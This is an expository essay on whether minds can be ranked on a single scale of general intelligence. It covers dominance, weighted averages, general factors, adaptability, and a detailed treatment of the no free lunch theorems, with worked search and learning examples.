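# Is there a single scale of general intelligence? Adaptability, trade-offs and the no free lunch theorems

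## What it would mean to rank all minds on one scale

General intelligence is the common ability, real or supposed, behind success at many different mental tasks. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) aim to build it into machines. Researchers in both fields still disagree about whether all minds can be ranked on one scale of general intelligence. If they can, then for any two people, animals or programs, either one is more intelligent than the other or they are equally intelligent.

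One side of the debate places all minds on a single line, ordered by intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, draws this line in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. A mouse is near the left end, followed by a chimpanzee, then the "village idiot" and Albert Einstein almost side by side, and the line continues far to the right of them all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included a similar scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People who accept the line can still disagree about the distances. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky in 2006 that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Forecasts of an "intelligence explosion" often depend on the line too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless there is an ordered quantity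 to put on the vertical axis.

The other side sees minds as a collection of specialists with no overall order. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, asks in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) how anyone would arrange a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla in ascending order. According to Kelly, a squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do. Some on this side also cite the no free lunch theorems, proofs that all algorithms of a certain kind perform equally well on average over a suitably symmetric set of problems. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence only looks general to humans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported.

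### Dominance, weighted averages and general factors

The two sides often misunderstand each other because "a single scale" can mean at least three different things. An example with three agents, each scored out of ten on three tasks, shows the differences. An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, an animal or a program.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
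|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5.3 | 7.9 |

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A dominates B, regardless of how much each task matters. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A does better on tasks 1 and 3 and C does better on task 2. Mathematicians call an ordering partial if it leaves some pairs unranked like this, and total if it ranks every pair. Even people who try to measure intelligence may expect some pairs to be unranked. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) assigns levels to agents but acknowledges that "true intelligence probably is not a total ordering".

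Some of the best-known definitions of superintelligence define it as dominance or something close to it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". They also quote Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". Neither definition requires a number for intelligence, so a machine could meet Good's even if no sensible scale ranked a squirrel against an octopus.

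A weighted average ranks every pair, but someone has to choose the weights. Equal weights put A ahead of C, while weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 put C ahead, by 7.9 to 6.2. If tasks 1 and 3 always share the remaining weight equally, the order flips once task 2 carries more than about 54 per cent of the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard this freedom as fatal. They argue that for any model that gives a system an intelligence of, say, 3.56, another model about as plausible will give a very different figure. The objection has force for A and C but not for A and B, because no set of positive weights puts B above A. How much it matters in practice is an empirical question, because it depends on how often two real minds keep the same order under all positive weights, as A and B do.

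*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematical ability, working memory and auditory processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 did better in seven areas and tied in the other three, so no reweighting of the ten scores could put GPT-4 ahead.

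The size of GPT-5's total is much less secure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for complete failure in another. Fourati recalculated the totals with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so weak areas lower the total sharply. GPT-5's total fell from 58 per cent on Fourati's ordinary average (a point above the original) to 16 per cent. Even that figure depends on Fourati replacing scores of zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which would otherwise have made its total zero.

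A general factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of what a set of positively correlated tests have in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed such a variable, g, to explain this. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores.

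A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, so it can appear or vanish when the population changes, even if no individual agent does. Among A, B and C, scores on task 2 correlate negatively with scores on task 1 (−0.64) and task 3 (−0.72). If a fourth agent that scores 1 on every task joins them, those correlations become 0.48 and 0.58. Tasks 1 and 3 correlate at 0.99 either way. Four agents are far too few for a real analysis, but all the correlations are now positive, which could suggest a general factor even though A and C are no easier to rank than before.

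A general factor also doesn't measure how well someone would do on tasks outside the tests. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares it with physical fitness. If many people were tested on a sprint, a marathon, a swim and some basketball throws, one would expect their results to correlate and yield a fitness factor, but even a very fit person would be helpless on the surface of Venus.

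Each kind of evidence bears more on some versions of the scale than on others. The no free lunch theorems and most formal definitions of intelligence concern averages. Both start from a set of problems and a way of weighting them, and derive what follows. Experiments on animals bear mostly on dominance, since they can show whether an animal that gains in one ability loses in another. Human test scores are the main evidence for a general factor. Measurements of AI systems can bear on a general factor, when many models take the same tests, and on dominance, when a new model replaces an old one. Evidence for one version is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For instance, a strong general factor among people would not determine how to weight acorn memory against algebra.

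### Performance and adaptability

Scores like those in the table measure performance, or what an agent can do now. Many people instead use "intelligence" to mean adaptability, or how readily an agent learns to do what it could not do before. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and both ideas recur in them. The AI researcher H. Masum defines intelligence as "doing well at a broad range of tasks", while the psychologist H. Woodrow defines it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) divides adaptability into the time an agent takes to learn a new task and the range of tasks it can learn.

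The two can rank the same pair in opposite orders. In their longer paper of the same year, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult knows more and makes fewer mistakes, while the child may adapt to new situations faster. They also describe two agents that earn rewards over repeated rounds. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round and stays with it. The other spends 80 rounds experimenting, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. Which agent ranks higher depends on how many rounds are counted. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. They are equal at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds the experimenter leads by 936 to 900.

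Chollet argues that performance alone is a poor guide to intelligence in machines, because designers can raise it by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have been good at learning, but a program can play well without being good at learning. Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet therefore measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

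The boundary between performance and adaptability is not sharp. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which sounds like performance, but they regard learning as implicit in it, since an agent can hardly succeed in many unfamiliar environments without adapting to them. Measuring adaptability instead doesn't by itself produce a single scale, because one agent may learn languages quickly and mazes slowly, while another does the reverse. If the numbers in the table were speeds of learning, we would still need weights to rank A against C.

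### Problems, assumptions and limits

Weights look less arbitrary when they describe how often an agent meets different problems. A problem distribution, written P(f), gives these probabilities. Each problem is represented by an objective function, f, which assigns a value to each candidate solution and is unknown to the searcher. For a delivery driver, the candidates might be routes and the value of each its length. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 then describe an environment where eight problems in ten resemble task 2, and C does better than A there. But weights can also express how much somebody cares about each task, and those weights can't be determined by observing the world.

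LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about which distribution of problems counts. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means good performance across all computable environments. According to The Decoder, Hassabis also granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it learns from. Chollet draws the same contrast for the no free lunch theorems, which treat every possible problem as equally likely, whereas the laws of physics produce a much narrower range.

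An agent that meets only some of the possible problems can do better by guessing what they will be like. Its inductive bias is what it assumes, before seeing any data, about which patterns are likely. Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for this bias with a question from intelligence tests: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, on the rule that the k-th number is 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Since both rules fit the data, an agent needs some other basis for choosing between them, such as a preference for simple rules, which helps wherever simple rules are common.

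A bias that helps on one problem may hurt on another. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, apparently because they can use perceptual strategies that suit navigation. But Chollet reports that when people are asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

A preference for simplicity needs a measure of it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a string of binary digits x,

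K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed general-purpose computer and p is a program for it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a few lines of code can print it. A trillion digits from coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the string itself. Changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of digits, the length of a program by which the new machine imitates the old one, whatever the string. Legg and Hutter apply the measure to environments and give the simpler ones more weight, which lets them weight problems without consulting a list of things humans happen to value. The drawback is that no procedure can calculate K for every string.

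Dominance also raises the question of which designs are possible. The trade-off frontier is the set of possible designs that no one can improve on one task without making them worse on another. If A, B and C were the only possible designs, A and C would be on the frontier and B would not. An engineer could replace B with A and do better on all three tasks, but replacing A with C to do better on task 2 would mean doing worse on tasks 1 and 3.

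Kelly appeals to the engineering maxim that one cannot optimise every dimension and can only make trade-offs. That holds on the frontier, where improving on one dimension means getting worse on another, so whether it limits a particular mind depends on how close that mind is to the frontier. A reader made this point in reply to an essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective that shares Kelly's view. The reader argued that humans outdo lizards at a huge variety of problems and may themselves be far from the frontier. The reader compared intelligence to speed, which cannot exceed the speed of light, though machines still travel far faster than any human body can.

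## What the no free lunch theorems prove

Kelly's maxim that engineers can only make trade-offs holds as a theorem in one mathematical setting. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if every possible problem of a certain kind counts equally, no search algorithm can gain on some problems without losing as much on the others. All algorithms then have the same average performance, and a blind random search does as well as the most carefully designed method. For example, hill climbing, which moves from each point to the best of its neighbours, is on average no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which moves to the worst.

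In this setting no algorithm dominates another, so every algorithm is on the trade-off frontier. That conclusion depends on how problems, algorithms and performance are defined.

### Problems, algorithms and performance

The theorems apply to searches through a finite set of candidates, X. An objective function f gives each candidate a value from a finite set, Y, and each such function is a separate problem. There are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| is the number of candidates and |Y| is the number of possible values, so ten candidates and ten values allow ten billion functions. The restriction to finite sets excludes little that a digital computer can do, since computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64.

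An algorithm queries one candidate at a time and receives its value, with no other information about f. Wolpert and Macready define an algorithm as a rule that takes any record of past candidates and their values and returns a candidate not yet in the record. The definition covers hill climbing, simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck) and evolutionary algorithms, which make new candidates by altering and recombining good ones.

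It excludes methods that use information about unfinished solutions. For example, a program that plans deliveries by "branch and bound" can discard every route that begins with a certain stretch of road once that stretch alone is longer than some complete route. This requires the lengths of partial routes, which a query doesn't supply.

Wolpert and Macready assume that an algorithm never queries the same candidate twice. Many real programs do, because they keep no record of which candidates they have queried, so only their distinct queries count. Performance after m queries depends only on the m values found, in order. The measure could be the lowest value so far or the number of queries needed to reach some target, but it can't include the time the computer spent choosing candidates.

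### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let d be a sequence of m values, and let P(d | f, m, a) be the probability that algorithm a finds exactly those values, in that order, in its first m queries on f. If a involves no randomness, this probability is either 1 or 0. According to Wolpert and Macready's Theorem 1, any two algorithms a and b satisfy

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all |Y|^|X| objective functions. For algorithms without randomness, this means that the number of functions on which a finds the sequence d equals the number on which b finds it. Since performance depends only on the sequence, every measure of performance has the same average under a as under b.

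The proof works by counting functions. Whichever candidate an algorithm queries first, equal numbers of functions give it each possible value. After some queries, the functions that agree with the values found so far can still take any values on the remaining candidates, so equal numbers of them give the next candidate each possible value. Every possible value is therefore equally likely to come next, regardless of the earlier values and of how the algorithm chose the candidate.

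Each query therefore divides the number of functions that fit the record by |Y|. After m queries, exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions fit any given sequence d, and this number doesn't depend on the algorithm. Wolpert and Macready's intuitive explanation is that, when one sums over all functions, the "past performance of an algorithm has no bearing on its future performance".

The result also holds for algorithms that make random choices. Such an algorithm is equivalent to picking a fixed rule at random, and if all the fixed rules have the same average performance, any mixture of them has that average too.

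### Eight functions on three points

A small case makes the theorem easy to check by hand. Suppose there are three candidates in a row, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 possible functions. The aim is to find a 1 in as few queries as possible, and searching the function with no 1 counts as three queries.

The table compares three search rules. "Left to right" and "right to left" each follow a fixed order. "Middle first" is adaptive. It starts in the middle, then goes left if the value there is 0 and right if it is 1. For each rule, the table lists the values in the order the rule would find them if it carried on to the end, followed by the number of queries up to the first 1.

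| Function (left, middle, right) | Left to right: values | Queries | Right to left: values | Queries | Middle first: values | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 3 | 000 | 3 | 000 | 3 |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 010 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 110 | 1 | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 001 | 3 | 010 | 2 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 011 | 2 | 101 | 1 |
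| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | | 14 | | 14 |

Every rule takes 14 queries in total, or 1.75 per function. The same total follows from a formula in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If n of the |X| candidates are good, finding one takes (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries on average. With three candidates, that is 2 queries for each of the three functions with a single 1, 4/3 for each of the three with two 1s, and 1 for the function with three. Those add up to 11, and the function with no 1s adds 3, for a total of 14.

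The rules tie because each column of values contains all eight sequences from 000 to 111 exactly once. Changing the rule changes only which function produces which sequence, so no measure that depends only on the sequences can distinguish between the rules.

Adapting to the results doesn't help. In this task it hardly could, because the search ends at the first 1, so "middle first" never chooses a query after finding one. Suppose instead that the aim is to collect as many 1s as possible in two queries. The second choice now depends on the first result, but "middle first" still collects eight 1s across the eight functions, the same as "left to right". After a 1 in the middle, four functions remain possible. Two have a 1 on the right and two have a 1 on the left, so going right is no better than going left.

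The average performance that all algorithms share can still be good. Suppose there are 100 possible values and an algorithm must find a candidate with the best one. Averaged over all functions, each query has a 1 in 100 chance of success, so the chance of missing 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Every algorithm therefore succeeds within 300 queries on about 95 per cent of all possible functions, even if there are millions of candidates. Wolpert and Macready suggest using calculations like this as a benchmark. If an algorithm's best value improves no faster than the average over all functions, there is little reason to call it well suited to the problem.

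### Performance as alignment

The tie disappears when some functions are more likely than others. Let P(f) be the problem distribution. The expected performance of algorithm a after m queries is

E(Φ | m, a) = Σ P(f) × E(Φ | f, m, a),

where Φ is the chosen measure of performance and the sum runs over all functions. The right-hand side is an inner product: it multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. One list contains the probability of each function, and the other contains the algorithm's performance on each.

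For "left to right", the list of queries in the table is (3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1). If each function has a probability of 1/8, the inner product of this list and the probabilities is 14/8, or an average of 1.75 queries. Now suppose that only 001 and 011 ever occur, equally often. "Left to right" then takes 2.5 queries on average, "middle first" takes 2, and "right to left" takes only 1, because both functions have a 1 at the right-hand end.

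Wolpert and Macready also describe the formula geometrically. For each rule, we can list whether the first query finds a 1 in each of the eight cases, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. The list for "left to right" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the list for "right to left" is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Each contains four 1s, as does the list for any other rule. We can treat these lists as arrows in a space of eight dimensions. The arrows point in different directions, but they all have the same length and make an angle of 45 degrees with the diagonal, which represents the uniform distribution, so they lie on a cone around it. A non-uniform distribution is an arrow that leans away from the diagonal, and the rules whose arrows are closest to its direction succeed most often.

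In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) places this inner product "at the heart of all search". The formula holds for every problem distribution, whereas the equality of averages follows in special cases such as the uniform distribution. The formula puts everything relevant about the algorithm in one list and everything relevant about the world in a separate list. An algorithm's performance depends on how well the two lists match, so it makes no sense to call an algorithm good without assuming, at least implicitly, a problem distribution P(f).

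The formula also shows why many algorithms work well despite the theorems. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Researchers have spent decades improving algorithms for it. In Wolpert and Macready's terms, this work has aligned the algorithms with the distribution of tours that interest researchers, even though nobody has written that distribution down.

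### What the uniform average is for

Many readers take the theorems as a claim about the real world. In *No Free Lunch*, an anthology introduction to the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian note that an algorithm that beats others on a set of tests must do worse on average over all other problems. They conclude that by presenting test results in favour of a new algorithm, "you are actually proving it's worse".

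The eight functions show where this goes too far. On 001 and 011, "right to left" averages 1 query and "left to right" averages 2.5. On the other six functions, "right to left" averages 2 and "left to right" averages 1.5. This compensating loss is real, but it makes "right to left" worse only for someone who expects to meet those six functions, and it never occurs if only 001 and 011 arise.

Wolpert also rejects the claim about the world. He wrote in 2020 that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving results about other distributions and for comparing algorithms, and that the theorems "in no sense" advocate it. He and Macready had already written in 1997 that the problems a practitioner meets are certainly not uniformly distributed.

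They did conclude, though, that if a practitioner knows something about the problems but doesn't build it into the algorithm, nothing guarantees that the algorithm will work well. It isn't enough for the problems to have some structure, because different structures may suit different algorithms.

Wolpert supports this with another theorem, which averages over problem distributions instead of problems. For the eight functions, a distribution is any list of eight non-negative numbers that add up to 1. If all such lists are weighted equally, each function's average probability is 1/8 by symmetry, so every rule again averages 1.75 queries. An algorithm that does better than another under some distributions must therefore do correspondingly worse under others.

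Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, regard this kind of argument as inconclusive, because someone who saw no reason to weight all problems equally will see no more reason to weight all distributions equally. That seems a sound objection to treating either average as a forecast. The practical lesson still holds, since knowing that the world has structure isn't enough to determine which algorithm to use.

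### Learning from examples

The earliest no free lunch theorems were about supervised learning, not search. In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the correct answers and has to predict the answers for other cases. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, showed that good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, found that, for any two learning algorithms, there are "as many" possible targets on which the first has the lower expected error as targets on which the second does. Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler.

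*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the values of m inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit those observations. For any input the learner hasn't seen, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions assign it each possible value, so the observations don't favor any value over another.

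In their example, the inputs and values are both the whole numbers from 0 to 18, so n and k are both 19. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). Most people would guess 0, using the rule f(x) = x. But about 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit the three observations, and for each possible value of f(0), about 15 quintillion of them (19¹⁵) give that value.

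More data wouldn't change this. If the learner had seen that f(x) = x for every input from 1 to 18, there would still be 19 possible functions, one for each value of f(0), and a guess of 0 would still be right for only one of them. Only an inductive bias makes 0 the better guess, and the counting argument gives no reason to prefer one bias to another.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the same point with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether a bowl will be tasty, based only on the previous days. There are eight possible histories, since each day's bowl is either tasty or not. There are 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule must give one of two answers for each of seven possible pasts (no days yet, two one-day pasts and four two-day pasts). Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories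 and three errors in one history. This is true both of a rule that expects tomorrow to be like today and of a rule that expects the opposite.

These results count errors only on inputs that were not among the examples. Otherwise, a learner could gain an advantage just by remembering the examples. In the example with 19 inputs, a learner that remembers the three values it has seen and guesses the rest gets about 3.8 of the 19 right on average over all functions, while one that ignores the data and always answers 0 gets one right. On the 16 unseen inputs, both average 16/19 (about 0.84) correct answers.

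Wolpert considers error on unseen inputs the more natural measure of how well a learner generalises. Most learning theory uses error on all inputs, including any seen in training. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that Wolpert's measure is clearly better when the answers are partly random, because a learner then still has something to estimate about inputs it has already seen.

The ties also depend on how errors are scored. They hold when every wrong answer counts the same, but Wolpert pointed out in a 1995 working paper that they can fail under other scores, such as the squared distance between the guess and the truth. If all 19 values are equally likely, always guessing 9 gives an average squared error of 30, while always guessing 0 gives 111. The learner that guesses 9 does better only because it avoids the extremes. It has learned nothing about the function and doesn't need to assume that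 some functions are more likely than others.

The main criticism of the supervised learning theorems is that averaging uniformly assumes from the start that learning is impossible. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a 1995 response to Schaffer, argues that the conservation law is true but relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely however many cases one has seen, the seen cases carry no information about the unseen ones, so it is unsurprising that all learners perform equally well on average.

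Wolpert replied in 1996 that people who use a particular algorithm can't formally justify it unless they can show that the true distribution suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert needs to justify the uniform distribution, or any distribution over learning situations at all. The two sides disagree less about practice than this suggests, since Wolpert wrote in the same paper that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in the real world. They disagree about what can be justified without assumptions, and the counting argument does show that the data alone can't justify the choice of algorithm.

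Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a weaker theorem that doesn't average over tasks. For any algorithm that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, for any learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error over all inputs is at least a quarter, while some other learner makes no errors. This rules out a learner that succeeds wherever success is possible, but it doesn't show that all learners are equally good.

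Some learners can dominate others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable rules for predicting endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Belot shows that for each rule there is another that does well in every situation where the original does, and in some others. Each rule also has an "evil twin" that does well only where the original doesn't. So in Belot's setting, one learner is better than the other in some pairs, other pairs can't be ranked, and no learner is best overall.

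### Memory, computing time and worst cases

The equality in Theorem 1 also depends on what Wolpert and Macready chose to leave out, including memory. A version of "left to right" that keeps no record might query each candidate twice before moving on. If repeats count, this version needs one query to find a 1 on the left, three to find one in the middle, and five to reach the right-hand end. Its total over the eight functions is 20, compared with 14 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version is never slower and is faster on four functions, so it dominates the version without memory over all possible problems.

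*Beyond No Free Lunch* (Marshall and Hinton, 2009) compares a search in random order without repeats with a randomly chosen search that may repeat queries. Whatever the problem distribution, the search without repeats does at least as well on average, as long as performance never falls when a search finds more distinct values. Wolpert and Macready observed that any algorithm that repeats queries would become more efficient if it stored the points it had already visited. They excluded repeats because these distort comparisons between search strategies. But when we compare whole agents, memory is part of what makes one agent better than another.

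The theorems also don't count computing time. An algorithm that takes a second to choose each candidate and one that takes a year perform equally well if they find the same values. Marshall and Hinton note that working through the candidates one by one takes very little time and memory per query. A method that chooses candidates in a more elaborate way has to save enough queries to make up for its extra computation. If two methods find the same values on every function and one is always faster, the faster one is better on every function once time counts.

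The restriction to finite sets matters in theory, though little for digital computers. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) considers functions defined on the real numbers, which provide infinitely many candidates. It concludes that the no free lunch theorems don't hold there, except in a few extreme cases.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can have very different patterns of wins and losses. Wolpert and Macready call the difference a head-to-head minimax distinction when the first algorithm beats the second by a certain margin on some function, but the second never beats the first by that margin. Their averages can still be equal if the second wins more often by smaller amounts.

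For example, "right to left" finds a 1 two queries sooner than "middle first" on 001 and one query sooner on 101. "Middle first" finds a 1 one query sooner on each of 010, 100 and 110. The leads total three queries for each order, as the theorem requires. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind a rival would still have a reason to choose "right to left", because it is never more than one query behind "middle first".

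In 1997 Wolpert and Macready knew little about how common such head-to-head distinctions are. They proved that none can arise when two algorithms have queried entirely different candidates, as two hill climbers might if they start far apart. In 2020 Wolpert speculated that these distinctions might eventually justify some widely used methods that the averages can't justify.

These comparisons don't necessarily produce a ranking, though. There is no such distinction between "left to right" and "right to left", because each beats the other by two queries on one function and by one query on another. There is also none between "left to right" and "middle first", because each beats the other by one query on two functions. A single scale that reflected these comparisons would put "left to right" level with both of the others, and therefore put those two level with each other. But "right to left"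 has the advantage over "middle first".

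## Problem sets on which one algorithm can beat another

The search rules in the eight-function example tie because every function is present and all are equally likely. Critics of the no free lunch theorems object that real problems are nothing like this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that all observations are equally possible "absurd when applied to any real world situations". Whether the objection succeeds depends on which sets of problems let one algorithm beat another, a question mathematicians have answered completely for finite sets.

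### Sets that survive shuffling

A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the candidates always gives a function in the set. In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley proved a sharper version of Wolpert and Macready's theorem. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

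For example, the set 001, 010 and 100 is closed, because shuffling one 1 and two 0s can't produce anything else. "Left to right", "right to left" and "middle first" each take six queries in total to find the 1s. Without 100, the set is no longer closed, and "right to left" takes three queries, "middle first" four and "left to right" five.

A card game shows why closure makes algorithms tie. Choosing one of these three functions at random is like dealing an ace and two kings face down, and an algorithm is a rule for choosing which card to turn over next. The cards already turned over show which cards are left but not where each one lies, so no order is better than another. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, traces this way of thinking to the computer scientist Joseph Culberson.

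Igel and Toussaint extended the result to problem distributions in which some functions are more likely than others. Their condition uses the histogram of a function, which counts how many candidates have each value. All algorithms tie on every measure if and only if

P(f) = P(g) whenever f and g have the same histogram.

A distribution can meet this condition and still be far from uniform. Suppose each of the three points independently has a 90 per cent chance of being a 1. The function 111 then has a probability of 0.729 and 000 has a probability of only 0.001, but 001, 010 and 100 are still equally likely, as are 011, 101 and 110. Because 1s are more common, all rules improve equally, finding a 1 in 1.11 queries on average, compared with 1.75 when all eight functions are equally likely.

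When the condition fails, Igel and Toussaint can always construct a measure on which two algorithms differ. Suppose 001 has probability 0.2 and 100 has probability 0.1. "Left to right" finds the values 0, 0, 1 in that order only on 001, and "right to left" does so only on 100. If an algorithm scores one point for finding this sequence and zero otherwise, "left to right" averages 0.2 and "right to left" averages 0.1.

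That measure wouldn't matter in practice, and the difference on a more useful one could be tiny. If 001 had a probability of 0.126, 100 had a probability of 0.124 and the other six functions stayed at 0.125, "right to left" would find a 1 only 0.004 queries sooner than "left to right" on average. Igel and Toussaint therefore write that breaking the condition guarantees only the possibility of a "free appetizer".

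### How rare closed sets are

A closed set that contains one function must contain every function with the same histogram. With three points and two values, there are eight functions and four histograms, since a function can have zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set includes either all or none of the functions with each histogram, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed.

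In general, the number of histograms is the binomial coefficient

H = C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|),

and 2^H − 1 of the 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 non-empty sets are closed. The proportion falls extremely fast as the number of points grows.

| Points (two values) | Functions | Histograms | Closed sets | All non-empty sets | Proportion closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 255 | 1 in 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 31 | 65,535 | about 1 in 2,100 |
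| 8 | 256 | 9 | 511 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 1 in 2 × 10⁷⁴ |

In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint give a proportion far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for eight points. That figure doesn't follow from their formula, and they may have read a natural logarithm as a base-ten one. The correct proportion is still negligible.

These counts are weaker evidence against the theorems than they look. They would matter if the set of real problems were a random draw from all possible sets, but it isn't. McDermott cites a reply by Whitley and Jean-Paul Watson that every particular set is extremely improbable by this measure, including the one we face. The argument treats all sets of functions as equally likely, much as the original theorem treats all functions as equally likely, and critics who reject the theorem's assumption can hardly accept this one. The same objection applies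 to Igel and Toussaint's result that a randomly chosen problem distribution has zero probability of producing a tie.

### Steepness and local minima

A better argument starts from the fact that in many real problems, some candidates are neighbours, such as two dial settings one notch apart or two delivery routes that differ by one swap. Igel and Toussaint show that quite mild assumptions about neighbours are enough for algorithms to differ in average performance.

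One such assumption limits steepness, the largest difference in value between any two neighbours. Suppose that on every map in a set, the height of the land changes by at most 100 metres from one point to the next. If one of the maps has a summit 3,000 metres above its lowest valley, we can shuffle its heights so that the summit is next to the valley floor. The shuffled map breaks the limit, so it isn't in the set, and the set isn't closed. The same argument works for any limit smaller than the largest range of values within a single function.

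Limiting the number of local minima can also keep a set from being closed. A local minimum is a point with a lower value than all its neighbours, where a search that only moves downhill gets stuck. Suppose the candidates are strings of n binary digits, and two strings are neighbours if they differ in one digit. A function can then have as many as 2^(n−1) local minima. It reaches this maximum if, for example, it gives the value 0 to every string with an even number of 1s and the value 1 to every other string, because all the neighbours of a string with value 0 then have value 1. If no function in a set has as many local minima as a shuffle of its values could produce, the set isn't closed.

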